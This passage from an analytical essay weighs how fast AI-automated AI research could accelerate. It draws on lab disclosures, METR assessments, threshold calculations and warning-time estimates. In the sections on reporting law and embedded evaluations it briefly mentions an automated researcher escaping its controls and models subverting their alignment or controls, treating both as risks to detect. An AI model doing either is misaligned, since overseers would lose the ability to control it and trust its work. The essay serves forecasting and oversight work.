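A halt in the growth of chip supply would be more informative, because compute would level off while AI labour kept growing, much as in takeoff models. According to the same January 2026 post, continued acceleration under those conditions would be strong evidence that labour drives progress. A slowdown in supply is plausible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the largest data centres take years to build (four to five for one of Meta's) and that a major chip factory upgrade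 takes about two years.

Even then, the total number of chips would be a poor measure of experimental compute. A laboratory that raised the share of its chips used for experiments from 50% to 75% could run 1.5 times as many experiments without buying anything. Adding AI researchers would have the opposite effect, because they need chips to run on. A worldwide shortage would also affect every laboratory, leaving none for comparison. Analysts would have to estimate how much progress would have occurred without the shortage, which would require the same model they were trying to test.

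### What laboratories could publish

Some of the missing evidence already exists in company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues list data that laboratories could release, and the table shows the items most directly relevant to takeoff.

| Data | What it would help determine | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of software efficiency, and so r | Uncertain estimates |
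| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth of research labour, and so r | Mostly total headcounts |
| Yearly research spending by input, with a price index | Growth of research effort; labour's share; over time, some evidence on σ | A few estimates for single years |
| Inference used for research | How strongly better AI raises research effort | Almost nothing |
| Software efficiency at several scales | How far progress depends on larger training runs | Small outside experiments |
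| Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on real training problems | How well AI labour replaces human labour | Benchmarks and contests |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes publishing compute's share of research spending and rates this as highly feasible, since companies already track such costs for budgets and taxes. The figure would need to separate compute for experiments from compute for running AI researchers. Suppose a laboratory spends 67% of its budget on compute for experiments and 33% on people, and later spends 67% on compute for experiments, 13% on people and 20% on running AI researchers. Compute's share has risen from 67% to 87%, but the split between experiments and research labour has not changed.

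Data on how much is spent on running AI researchers would be especially valuable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index helps research as much as a 16–35% larger AI workforce. They multiply this gain (0.15 to 0.3 log points) by AI researchers' share of research spending to get the rise in total research effort. If the share is 10%, the rise is at most 0.03 log points, far below the 0.154 that would make progress self-sustaining. Even with the higher estimate, the share would have to exceed one half to reach that threshold without better research taste. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in about six months, but without the starting level, outsiders can't tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

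Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Competing laboratories have reason to keep such figures private, and existing transparency laws mostly do not require disclosure.

### What a good trial could still miss

Some effects take longer to appear than any affordable trial lasts. A team that suddenly gets ten times the labour may need months to reorganise its work, so a short trial would underestimate σ.

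β is hard to measure for a similar reason. METR found that the human effort behind each 1% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun stayed about the same while training became twice as fast, which implies a β close to zero. If β were really 0.48, as in computer chess, the effort per gain should have risen by about 39%. Yet METR's estimates of effort come from two interviews and an AI judge whose totals fell 37% below the contributors' own. A rise of that size could easily go unnoticed, and METR itself doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range.

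Better trials would do least to answer an objection about the researchers themselves. In the comments on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, one reader argues that an explosion would depend on some mental ability that AI systems can expand but people hardly can, such as getting good theories from very few experiments. Trials with people, or with AI systems that work like people, could not reveal the returns to such an ability. If early automated researchers failed to set off an explosion, that would show only that they had too little of the ability, and the next level might be enough.

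The post's author agrees that this may be true late in a takeoff. Early on, however, AI researchers may look much like a very large human workforce, particularly while people still manage them. If such a workforce gains little from extra labour, which a trial could test, the first rounds of improvement would be weaker, and AI systems would take longer to reach the stage where the trial's results no longer apply.

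## Does partly automated research already show how full automation would go?

AI systems already do much of the research at the leading laboratories, and in 2026 the laboratories began to publish figures on it. Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude was counted as leading when it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised.

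According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken them over. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. The grades don't measure how much faster the work goes.

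OpenAI's figures measure the amount of AI labour it uses. The share of its research compute spent on coding inference, which means running models that write code for its own staff, grew 100-fold in the six months to July. OpenAI also reports that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values this use at the prices outside customers pay. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's use rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August.

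### How large is the break?

We can only separate λ from β if the growth of research effort changes, and AI labour may now be changing it. If AI labour quickly raised research effort to four times its previous trend, the pace of progress would rise 1.5-fold if λ is 0.3 and 3.5-fold if λ is 0.9. We could tell these two outcomes apart even with today's crude measures of software progress.

But 100 times as much inference adds little to research effort until inference becomes a large share of spending, because each input counts in proportion to its share. If coding inference went from 0.1% to 10% of research spending, it added about 10% to research effort. If it went from 0.5% to 50%, it added about 64%.

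The dollar figures allow a rough estimate of how much agents contribute. METR valued skilled contributors' time in the NanoGPT speedrun at about $150 an hour, so $600 buys half of an eight-hour day. If agents cost half as much as staff, and experiments twice as much, agents account for about 14% of research spending and have added about 15% to research effort. That would raise the pace of progress by 4% with λ at 0.3 and by 14% with λ at 0.9. Nobody could measure changes this small. The median may also be misleading, because a few heavy users could spend far more.

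This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November report on Anthropic. If λ is 1 or below, that speed-up requires at least 1.7 times the research effort. Anthropic may have used agents much more heavily in November than OpenAI did in August. Agents are also likely worth more than they cost, since a laboratory whose use of them doubles every month is probably still buying less than is worthwhile.

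### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues sidestepped some of these problems when they compared the gain in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the 0.154 log points needed for self-sustaining progress. The threshold comes from this condition:

returns to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points per log point of software efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1. They use an estimate that software efficiency roughly triples each year, and they take research effort to triple as well, since staff at the leading laboratories grow two- to threefold and the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. Because staff and chips grow at about the same rate, the weight given to each hardly affects the result. They left out the recent boom in coding inference, partly because its share of spending was probably still low and partly because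 the estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024.

The last number is about 6.5, the number of index points by which scores rise across existing models with each additional log point of training compute (2.7 times as much). Cunningham and colleagues assume that a log point of software efficiency raises scores exactly as much as a log point of compute. One index point therefore requires 1/6.5, or about 0.154, log points of software efficiency. With returns of 1, producing that gain along a steady path takes 0.154 log points more research effort. If the new model adds more research effort than this, it adds more than the next equal gain requires, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues round the threshold to 15%.

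To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. In April 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is

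ln 4/16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the uplift over the same 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold. (The calculation combines the uplift from one model with the score of another, so the true gap may not be 16 points.)

The comparison depends heavily on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of efficiency growth, and each one implies a different threshold if research effort triples every year:

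| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Returns to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, main training run at frontier scale | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold, main training run | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold, all of training | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold, all of training | 2.10 | 0.07 |

With the last estimate, a gain of 0.087 would be enough. However, the 6.5 may be too high for algorithms, since Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements help mainly in large training runs. If a log point of software efficiency added only half as much to the index as a log point of compute, every threshold in the table would double.

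### Was the uplift really fourfold?

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 study by METR researchers in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers. METR (2026) criticised a different survey of Anthropic staff, from the company's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Most of these problems are likely to affect the fourfold figure too.

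Even an accurate answer could overstate the rise in research effort, because an engineer who works four times as fast adds only to research labour, which is one part of that effort. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, a fourfold rise in labour raises research effort 1.6-fold, and the gain per index point falls from 0.087 to 0.029.

Anthropic gave a more cautious figure in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes from a risk report in which the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast. This figure describes the pace of research, so converting it to research effort requires λ. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, which again gives 0.087 per point. If λ is 0.3, it takes ten times the effort and gives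 0.144. With returns of 1 and the same 16-point gap, a speed-up of less than twofold therefore keeps the average gain below the threshold unless λ is below about 0.28.

But an average since February 2025 can hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain rose in a straight line from zero over the 16 points, the latest point would be worth twice the average. That is 0.173 if the total uplift was fourfold, which is above the threshold, and 0.087 if it was twofold, which is below. So we can't tell from the published figures whether Anthropic had reached the threshold by mid-2026. Chan and colleagues, who rely on the same calculation, judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but that those from newer systems are probably approaching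 it.

### The case for an early answer

Cunningham and colleagues say that tracking the product of the three numbers, and projecting when it will pass 1, is arguably the most important measurement for judging whether acceleration will sustain itself. A 15% gain from a single index point would be hard to notice, but over five points the threshold amounts to more than a doubling of research effort, which a laboratory could hardly miss.

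Acceleration could also begin before full automation. METR faulted Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. If METR is right, partly automated research may be the early part of a takeoff, and data from it would require much less extrapolation than data from computer chess or manufacturing.

The evidence also extends beyond coding. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of AI systems and human researchers on decisions that arise in AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Research taste may be what limits an automated laboratory, and we can already observe AI systems acquiring some of it.

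How far an acceleration would go, however, depends on work that AI systems do not yet do.

### The easy tasks come first

Laboratories automate the tasks that AI systems do best. Suppose, as a simplification, that research consists of tasks in fixed proportions, 26% of the work no longer needs human time, and nothing else has changed. Staff can then complete 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as many projects. If they also do the collaborative 64% of the work twice as fast, they can complete about 2.4 times as many. A laboratory that automated 99% of the work could complete 100 times as many. Nearly all of the possible gain therefore comes from tasks that AI systems have not yet taken over.

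Even with perfect records from the first 90% of automation, we could not tell whether AI systems will eventually learn every task or whether 5% of the work will stay out of their reach. In both cases, staff are twice as productive at 50% automation and ten times as productive at 90%. The two cases differ only after 95%, because productivity can never rise more than 20-fold if the last 5% stays out of reach, however good the AI systems become at everything else.

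Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold research back. Tadepalli's capability condition is that AI systems take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. This condition can be assessed without such data only by assuming, as Tadepalli does, that long tasks follow a regular pattern. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* ranks large uplifts from automated coders among the weaker signals for a similar reason. Its author expects research taste to be the main constraint after full automation, and coding ability is weak evidence of research taste.

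Selection also distorts the measured uplift. Researchers use agents where agents help most, so a survey of those uses will overstate how much agents help with other work. And when experiments take little effort, people run ones they would previously have considered a waste of time. An estimate based on how long the same work would have taken without AI then includes the full time for each of these experiments.

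### Spurts that stall

A growth spurt, in which AI systems improve one process until another holds overall efficiency back, could look very convincing before it stalled.

Suppose AI systems can improve a process that uses 90% of a laboratory's compute, but not the one that uses the other 10%. A 1% rise in overall efficiency improves the AI systems, which raises the growth rate of the first process's efficiency by 1%. A 1% rise in that process's own efficiency lowers that growth rate by 0.5%, because ideas get harder to find. Overall progress accelerates until the first process is three times as efficient. By then, that process accounts for only 75% of the compute still needed, and overall efficiency has risen 2.5-fold. Progress then slows, and overall efficiency can never exceed ten times its starting level.

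A laboratory that measured its feedback loop early in this spurt would correctly find that progress was accelerating without outside help. It would be wrong only if it assumed that the loop would stay as strong. To predict the stall, it would need to know the share of compute that AI systems cannot make more efficient, which a single measure of overall progress does not show.

METR's agents in the NanoGPT speedrun showed a similar pattern on a small scale, with progress nearly stopping after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to apple-picking, where the agents quickly collect the fruit within reach and then find little more. The plateau applies to the agents METR tested, and a better model may get further before its progress slows.

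An acceleration could also be real and lasting but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. AI may improve quickly at work that a computer can check, including much of mathematics and programming, but slowly at work that depends on scarce data. Takeoff forecasts usually concern AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, so analysts need to measure the broader capabilities separately, even if the laboratories' research is plainly speeding up.

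### Faster staff, faster research?

The easiest quantities for laboratories to count are the least direct measures of research progress. At Anthropic, the average engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

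Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the papers in one such test in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. Anthropic says that measuring the speedup takes evidence from inside the companies.

Even a direct measure of faster progress could partly reflect faster growth in experimental compute, according to the January 2026 post. AI revenue makes this more likely, since better models bring in money that pays for more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, the loop through revenue adds to the loop through software, and together they can sustain acceleration when neither could alone. A laboratory might see all the signs of an explosion in 2026, and its progress might still slow if its supply of chips stopped growing.

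### An input that people cannot scale

Partly automated research may also provide little evidence about the mental input that the commenter on the January 2026 post says AI systems could expand but people hardly can. The effects of expanding it won't appear in the record until AI systems begin to do so. The commenter compares this to predicting how fast COVID-19 would spread from the number of years after 2010 that passed without the disease.

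The comment offers two other candidates for this missing input besides learning from fewer experiments. AI systems might train themselves in skills that have no immediate use but build on one another and become very effective after a million steps. Or they might develop new concepts so quickly that they do the equivalent of a thousand years of human theorising in a short period.

The post's author thinks AI researchers may at first resemble a large human workforce, and expects to observe the relevant returns as AI systems take over more research. Those observations may give some evidence about the middle of a takeoff.

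The commenter expects to learn less from such observations. If AI reaches a given level of ability without an explosion, that rules out only that level as the trigger, so the probability of an explosion should fall slowly. Meanwhile, AI revenue would pay for perhaps 100 times as much compute, so a later explosion would no longer be due to software alone.

Several years without an explosion would justify less relief than people would probably feel. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an explosion will never come and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next ten levels of AI capability. After five levels without one, the chance that it will still come falls from 50% to 33%, but the chance that it will come at the next level rises from 5% to 6.7%, because fewer possibilities remain.

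However, if no result from ordinary research labour counts against the missing input, then nothing in the record supports it either, and the forecaster's belief in it comes from their prior. Some of the candidates are also easier to observe than the commenter suggests. Researchers can already measure how much an AI system learns from each experiment, and *TasteVal* found steady improvement in how well AI systems choose experiments. The claim that some skills become useful only after a million steps is much harder to test in advance.

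### What would count as a test

The figures that laboratories published in 2026 cannot show whether takeoff will be fast or slow. Neither side's case requires Claude's share of the work at Anthropic to stay below 26%, or OpenAI's spending on agents to grow less than 100-fold.

Laboratories could test a new model's effect on research by giving it to randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest. The difference between the teams' results would show how much the extra capability helped. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of this kind among the data they would most like to have. One candidate would have been the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, since Willison guesses that the jump in OpenAI's spending in late July came when staff gained access to it. At the 15% threshold, a model five points better should raise research effort 2.2-fold and, with λ at 0.5, make research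 about 47% faster. The laboratory would have to measure what the research achieved, such as how much less compute a training run needs to reach a given score, and keep the early teams from passing their discoveries to the others.

That would measure the strength of the loop at one moment. To test whether it lasts, a laboratory could choose one branch of research, let AI systems do every step from picking the idea to checking the result, and hold the chips fixed through several generations of models. Suppose 1% more AI labour raises the pace of progress by 0.3%. If the combined returns, r × s, are 0.7, the fifth doubling of efficiency takes 43% longer than the first. If they are 1.5, it takes 24% less time. If 1% more AI labour instead raised the pace by 1%, the fifth doubling would take more than three times as long as the first when r × s is 0.7, and only 40% as long when it is 1.5.

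Analysts would also need to track the work that people still do. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on the US occupational database O*NET, so that laboratories could report where AI helps in the same terms. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how researchers allocate their time and how agent use compares with labour costs. If people's time became concentrated on a few tasks that successive models failed to shorten, that would be good evidence of a lasting bottleneck, but the case for one would weaken if those tasks kept changing and shrinking.

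The choice of research branch matters as much as the result. Progress is most likely to speed up briefly and then stall in work that is easy to check, such as writing faster chip code. Sustained acceleration in designing new architectures, where checking an idea may take a large training run, would be much stronger evidence for a fast takeoff.

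## When could the disagreement be settled, and would that be in time to act?

Forecasters disagree about what the decisive evidence will show and when it will arrive. Some expect better data to settle most of the dispute before full automation. Others expect to learn the answer from the first automated researchers, or only from a takeoff already under way. The date matters because laws, safeguards and emergency plans take time to put in place.

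### Three expected dates

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes the first view. Its estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and it concludes that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress. Cunningham and colleagues also hope for an early answer, since they plan to track the strength of the feedback loop and extrapolate to the date when it becomes self-sustaining.

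In January 2026, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* forecast some evidence within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030". It ranks evidence that research labour is self-reinforcing as the most persuasive, closely followed by evidence that compute is not a bottleneck.

In the comments, the same author defends the second view, expecting the first automated researchers to resemble a large human workforce. The third view belongs to the commenter who thinks an explosion depends on a mental ability that people can hardly expand. On that view, relevant evidence appears only once AI systems expand the ability, and each level of AI that passes without an explosion rules out an explosion only at that level.

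According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI says it has met its September 2026 goal of building an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 a system will make human researchers dispensable. If either date is roughly right, evidence that arrives in 2030 will come from the takeoff itself, too late to help forecast it.

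### What has come in since January

The January post ranks the signs that would make its author expect a fast takeoff. Most of the strong signs are still missing or ambiguous.

| Sign | Strength | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limits | Strong | Untested, because supply has kept growing fast |
| Trials show that gains from research labour compound | Strong | A few small trials with AI researchers, none published from inside a frontier laboratory |
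| Groups with few chips keep making large contributions | Strong | Some cases, but borrowed knowledge is hard to rule out |
| Findings from small experiments work at large scale | Strong | Some successes, but no measured success rate |
| Laboratories make up for scarce compute with talent | Medium | No clean comparison |
| Automated coders greatly raise productivity | Weak | Large gains, mostly self-reported |

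The post calls shorter doubling times at the leading laboratories the most immediate evidence, but warns that faster growth in experimental compute could also cause them. The most important new result of 2026 is evidence of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

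Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

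The author's first prediction came true within ten months. This is real evidence, and it has changed several forecasters' views, but it doesn't separate the effects of labour and compute well enough to settle the disagreement. A single unusually large training run could also raise the index for one generation of models, after which growth would fall back.

Outsiders have also looked for acceleration in revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. But combined growth can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company makes up a rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company always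 grows 3.5-fold a year and another always grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in a year when the faster company starts with a fifth of the total, and 6.8-fold in a year when it starts with half.

### How much warning would acceleration give?

Suppose that r is constant and above 1 and that nothing else holds research back. After full automation, research effort then rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the growth rate of efficiency follows

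g(t) = g₀/(1 − t/T), where T = 1/((λ−β) · g₀)

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the moment of full automation, t is the time since then, and T is the value of t at which the equation gives infinite growth. Real progress would hit some limit before then, so T is best read as the latest time by which the early pattern must break down. The growth rate is twice g₀ at T/2, four times g₀ at 3T/4 and ten times g₀ at 9T/10. When it has risen m-fold, the time left until T is T/m.

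Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, and the formula gives a similar result. With their numbers (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and 4.5 months for the first doubling), T is 19 months, and progress becomes ten times as fast after nine tenths of that time, or about 17 months.

A λ above 1 is hard to believe, so the table also shows a version with λ at 0.5 and the same r.

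| Growth rate relative to the start | Months elapsed (λ = 1.40) | Months left | Months elapsed (λ = 0.5) | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 | 13 | 16 | 33 |
| 2 times | 9.5 | 9.5 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 times | 14 | 5 | 37 | 12 |
| 10 times | 17 | 2 | 44 | 5 |

By the time progress is dramatically faster, most of the warning time has passed. A doubled growth rate also comes late, because in the second version software efficiency has already risen about 145-fold by then.

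These figures are also generous because Chan and colleagues start from roughly today's pace of software progress and leave out any jump in that pace when automation is complete. A jump would divide T by the same factor. With an eightfold jump, the median in Forethought's forecast, T falls from 19 months to 2.4, and the growth rate doubles again within about five weeks.

Analysts have to measure growth by averaging over some period, and during an acceleration the average lags behind the current rate. With T at 19 months, growth averaged over the past year reaches twice its starting rate only in month 14, when the true rate is already four times the starting rate. The analysis also takes time. METR began work at Anthropic on 12 August and published on 5 November, twelve weeks later. If a similar study used only data from before its first day, the public would read about the measured doubling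 in month 17, when progress would be almost ten times as fast as at the start and less than two months would remain before T.

Averaging over three months instead would bring publication forward to about month 14. But Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, so the window might contain only one new model, whose score alone would decide the result. Better models can also be harder to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on choices in the analysis.

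### Why a slow takeoff is hard to confirm

A temporary acceleration and a lasting one begin alike, so waiting to see whether an acceleration fades would not settle the disagreement early.

In the earlier example, a laboratory's AI systems can improve a process that uses 90% of its compute but not the one that uses the other 10%. At first, each 1% rise in the laboratory's overall efficiency raises its growth rate by a third of a percent. In a second laboratory, the same response holds permanently, as in the common model when λ − β is one third. Both laboratories start at a pace that would double efficiency every 4.5 months.

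| Months | Efficiency, spurt | Efficiency, lasting | Growth rate, spurt | Growth rate, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 0.97 | 1.86 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 0.56 | 2.60 |

(All values are relative to the start.)

After six months, the two laboratories' efficiency differs by about 6% and their growth rates by about 20%. The top of METR's interval for Anthropic was nearly twice the bottom, so an analyst with similar data could not tell the two laboratories apart. The difference would be clear by about month nine, at least to someone who could measure quickly. But T for the second laboratory is 19.5 months, so an observer who waited to see whether the acceleration would last would have used almost half the available time.

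Even a stall in progress would leave the dispute open, because a later AI system might learn to improve the process that was holding progress back. Confidence in a slow takeoff would have to build gradually, through repeated stalls or the failure of several generations of AI to ease the same bottleneck. An acceleration that lasted through many doublings would settle the question much faster, but by then little of the takeoff would be left to forecast.

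### The date depends on who is looking

Laboratories see the evidence first, because their staff know how much compute each model used, how research spending is divided and how many ideas came from AI systems. Even evaluators depend on what companies choose to show them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, draws on a version of that report containing five passages that the public version lacks, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

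The November assessment went further, but the public saw less of the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An insider may know months before the public that progress has sped up, without knowing whether the acceleration will last.

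Existing law does little to close the gap. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both mainly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Incident reports could reveal that an automated researcher had escaped its controls, but a takeoff could begin without any incident. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including these two laws and the European Union's code of practice, either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. It seems a company could comply fully without publishing enough for an outsider to estimate r or σ.

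Evaluators who work inside the companies could help more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it can't share publicly. Outsiders would need this information to estimate software efficiency, so the public may get METR's conclusions about acceleration without the numbers to check them.

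OpenAI's arrangement is aimed at other questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors and gives the subject as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The two pilots with the clearest published terms are narrow:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
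- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the quality of the company's internal alignment tests.

Both could matter a great deal for safety, but they aren't designed to measure how much AI speeds up research, how labour substitutes for compute, or how hard new ideas are to find. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

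Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of that pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and a later release of data on the perplexity of OpenAI's models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Alone, such data show only that the models got better, but together with the compute used to train each model, they would help outsiders estimate how fast software efficiency grew, and therefore r.

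### Acting before the answer arrives

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. They suggest, for example, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, procedures for pausing particular research workloads in data centres, and emergency plans for a loss of control. They also propose standard reports on research automation to governments and outside auditors. These reports could overcome some of the secrecy, since a company may be willing to show a regulator figures that it would not show a competitor.

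Preparation lets governments wait for better evidence because it shortens the time a measure needs to take effect. Under the warning formula, if a measure takes effect m months after the first alarm, the alarm has to come while the growth rate is still below T/m times its starting value. With T at 19 months, work on a law that takes a year would have to begin when progress is only 1.6 times as fast as at the start, which is close to the limit of what METR could detect at Anthropic. A measure that takes one month could wait until progress was 19 times as fast. People who distrust the current evidence therefore also have a reason to support preparation.

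There is still a serious case for waiting before slowing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation puts the feedback loop below 1, the threshold for sustaining itself, and nobody knows whether it would stay above 1 after crossing it. Slower research would delay whatever benefits AI brings, possibly including medical cures. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks, and they warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. Controls adopted during a false alarm might also be hard to remove.

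False alarms could be common. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 about whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave it 8%. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm goes off in 80% of the cases where such an acceleration is coming and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. Half of all alarms would then be false if we start from the experts' figure, and about three quarters if we start from the superforecasters'. Someone who accepts the lower figure should respond to an alarm only if failing to act in a real acceleration would do nearly three times as much harm as acting needlessly. A short pause may easily meet that threshold, but a permanent ban would need much stronger evidence.

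Stated triggers have problems too. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review sixteen weeks after that date.

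The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If that number were as uncertain as METR's own estimate from the capabilities index, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. An important decision that depended on whether the figure was above or below 2 would then have been settled almost by chance.

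A trigger works better if it specifies who measures, by what method, and what happens when the result is uncertain. For instance, a rule could require action once an independent evaluator estimates a greater than 30% chance that the threshold has been crossed, so that the company could not avoid acting by reporting a central estimate just below the threshold. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to say when one has begun, so triggers would have to rely on measurable quantities, such as the pace of efficiency gains or the share of research contributions that come from AI systems.

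The possible jump at full automation also affects where to set triggers. If progress suddenly became eight times as fast and then kept accelerating, even a perfect trigger set at full automation would leave only weeks to act. A trigger that gives more notice has to respond to partial automation, where the evidence is weaker and false alarms are more likely. Such a trigger suits measures that cost little and are easy to reverse, such as fuller reporting or closer monitoring of automated research. Governments that want the option of a pause would also have to agree during partial automation on who could order one, how to check compliance and when it would end.
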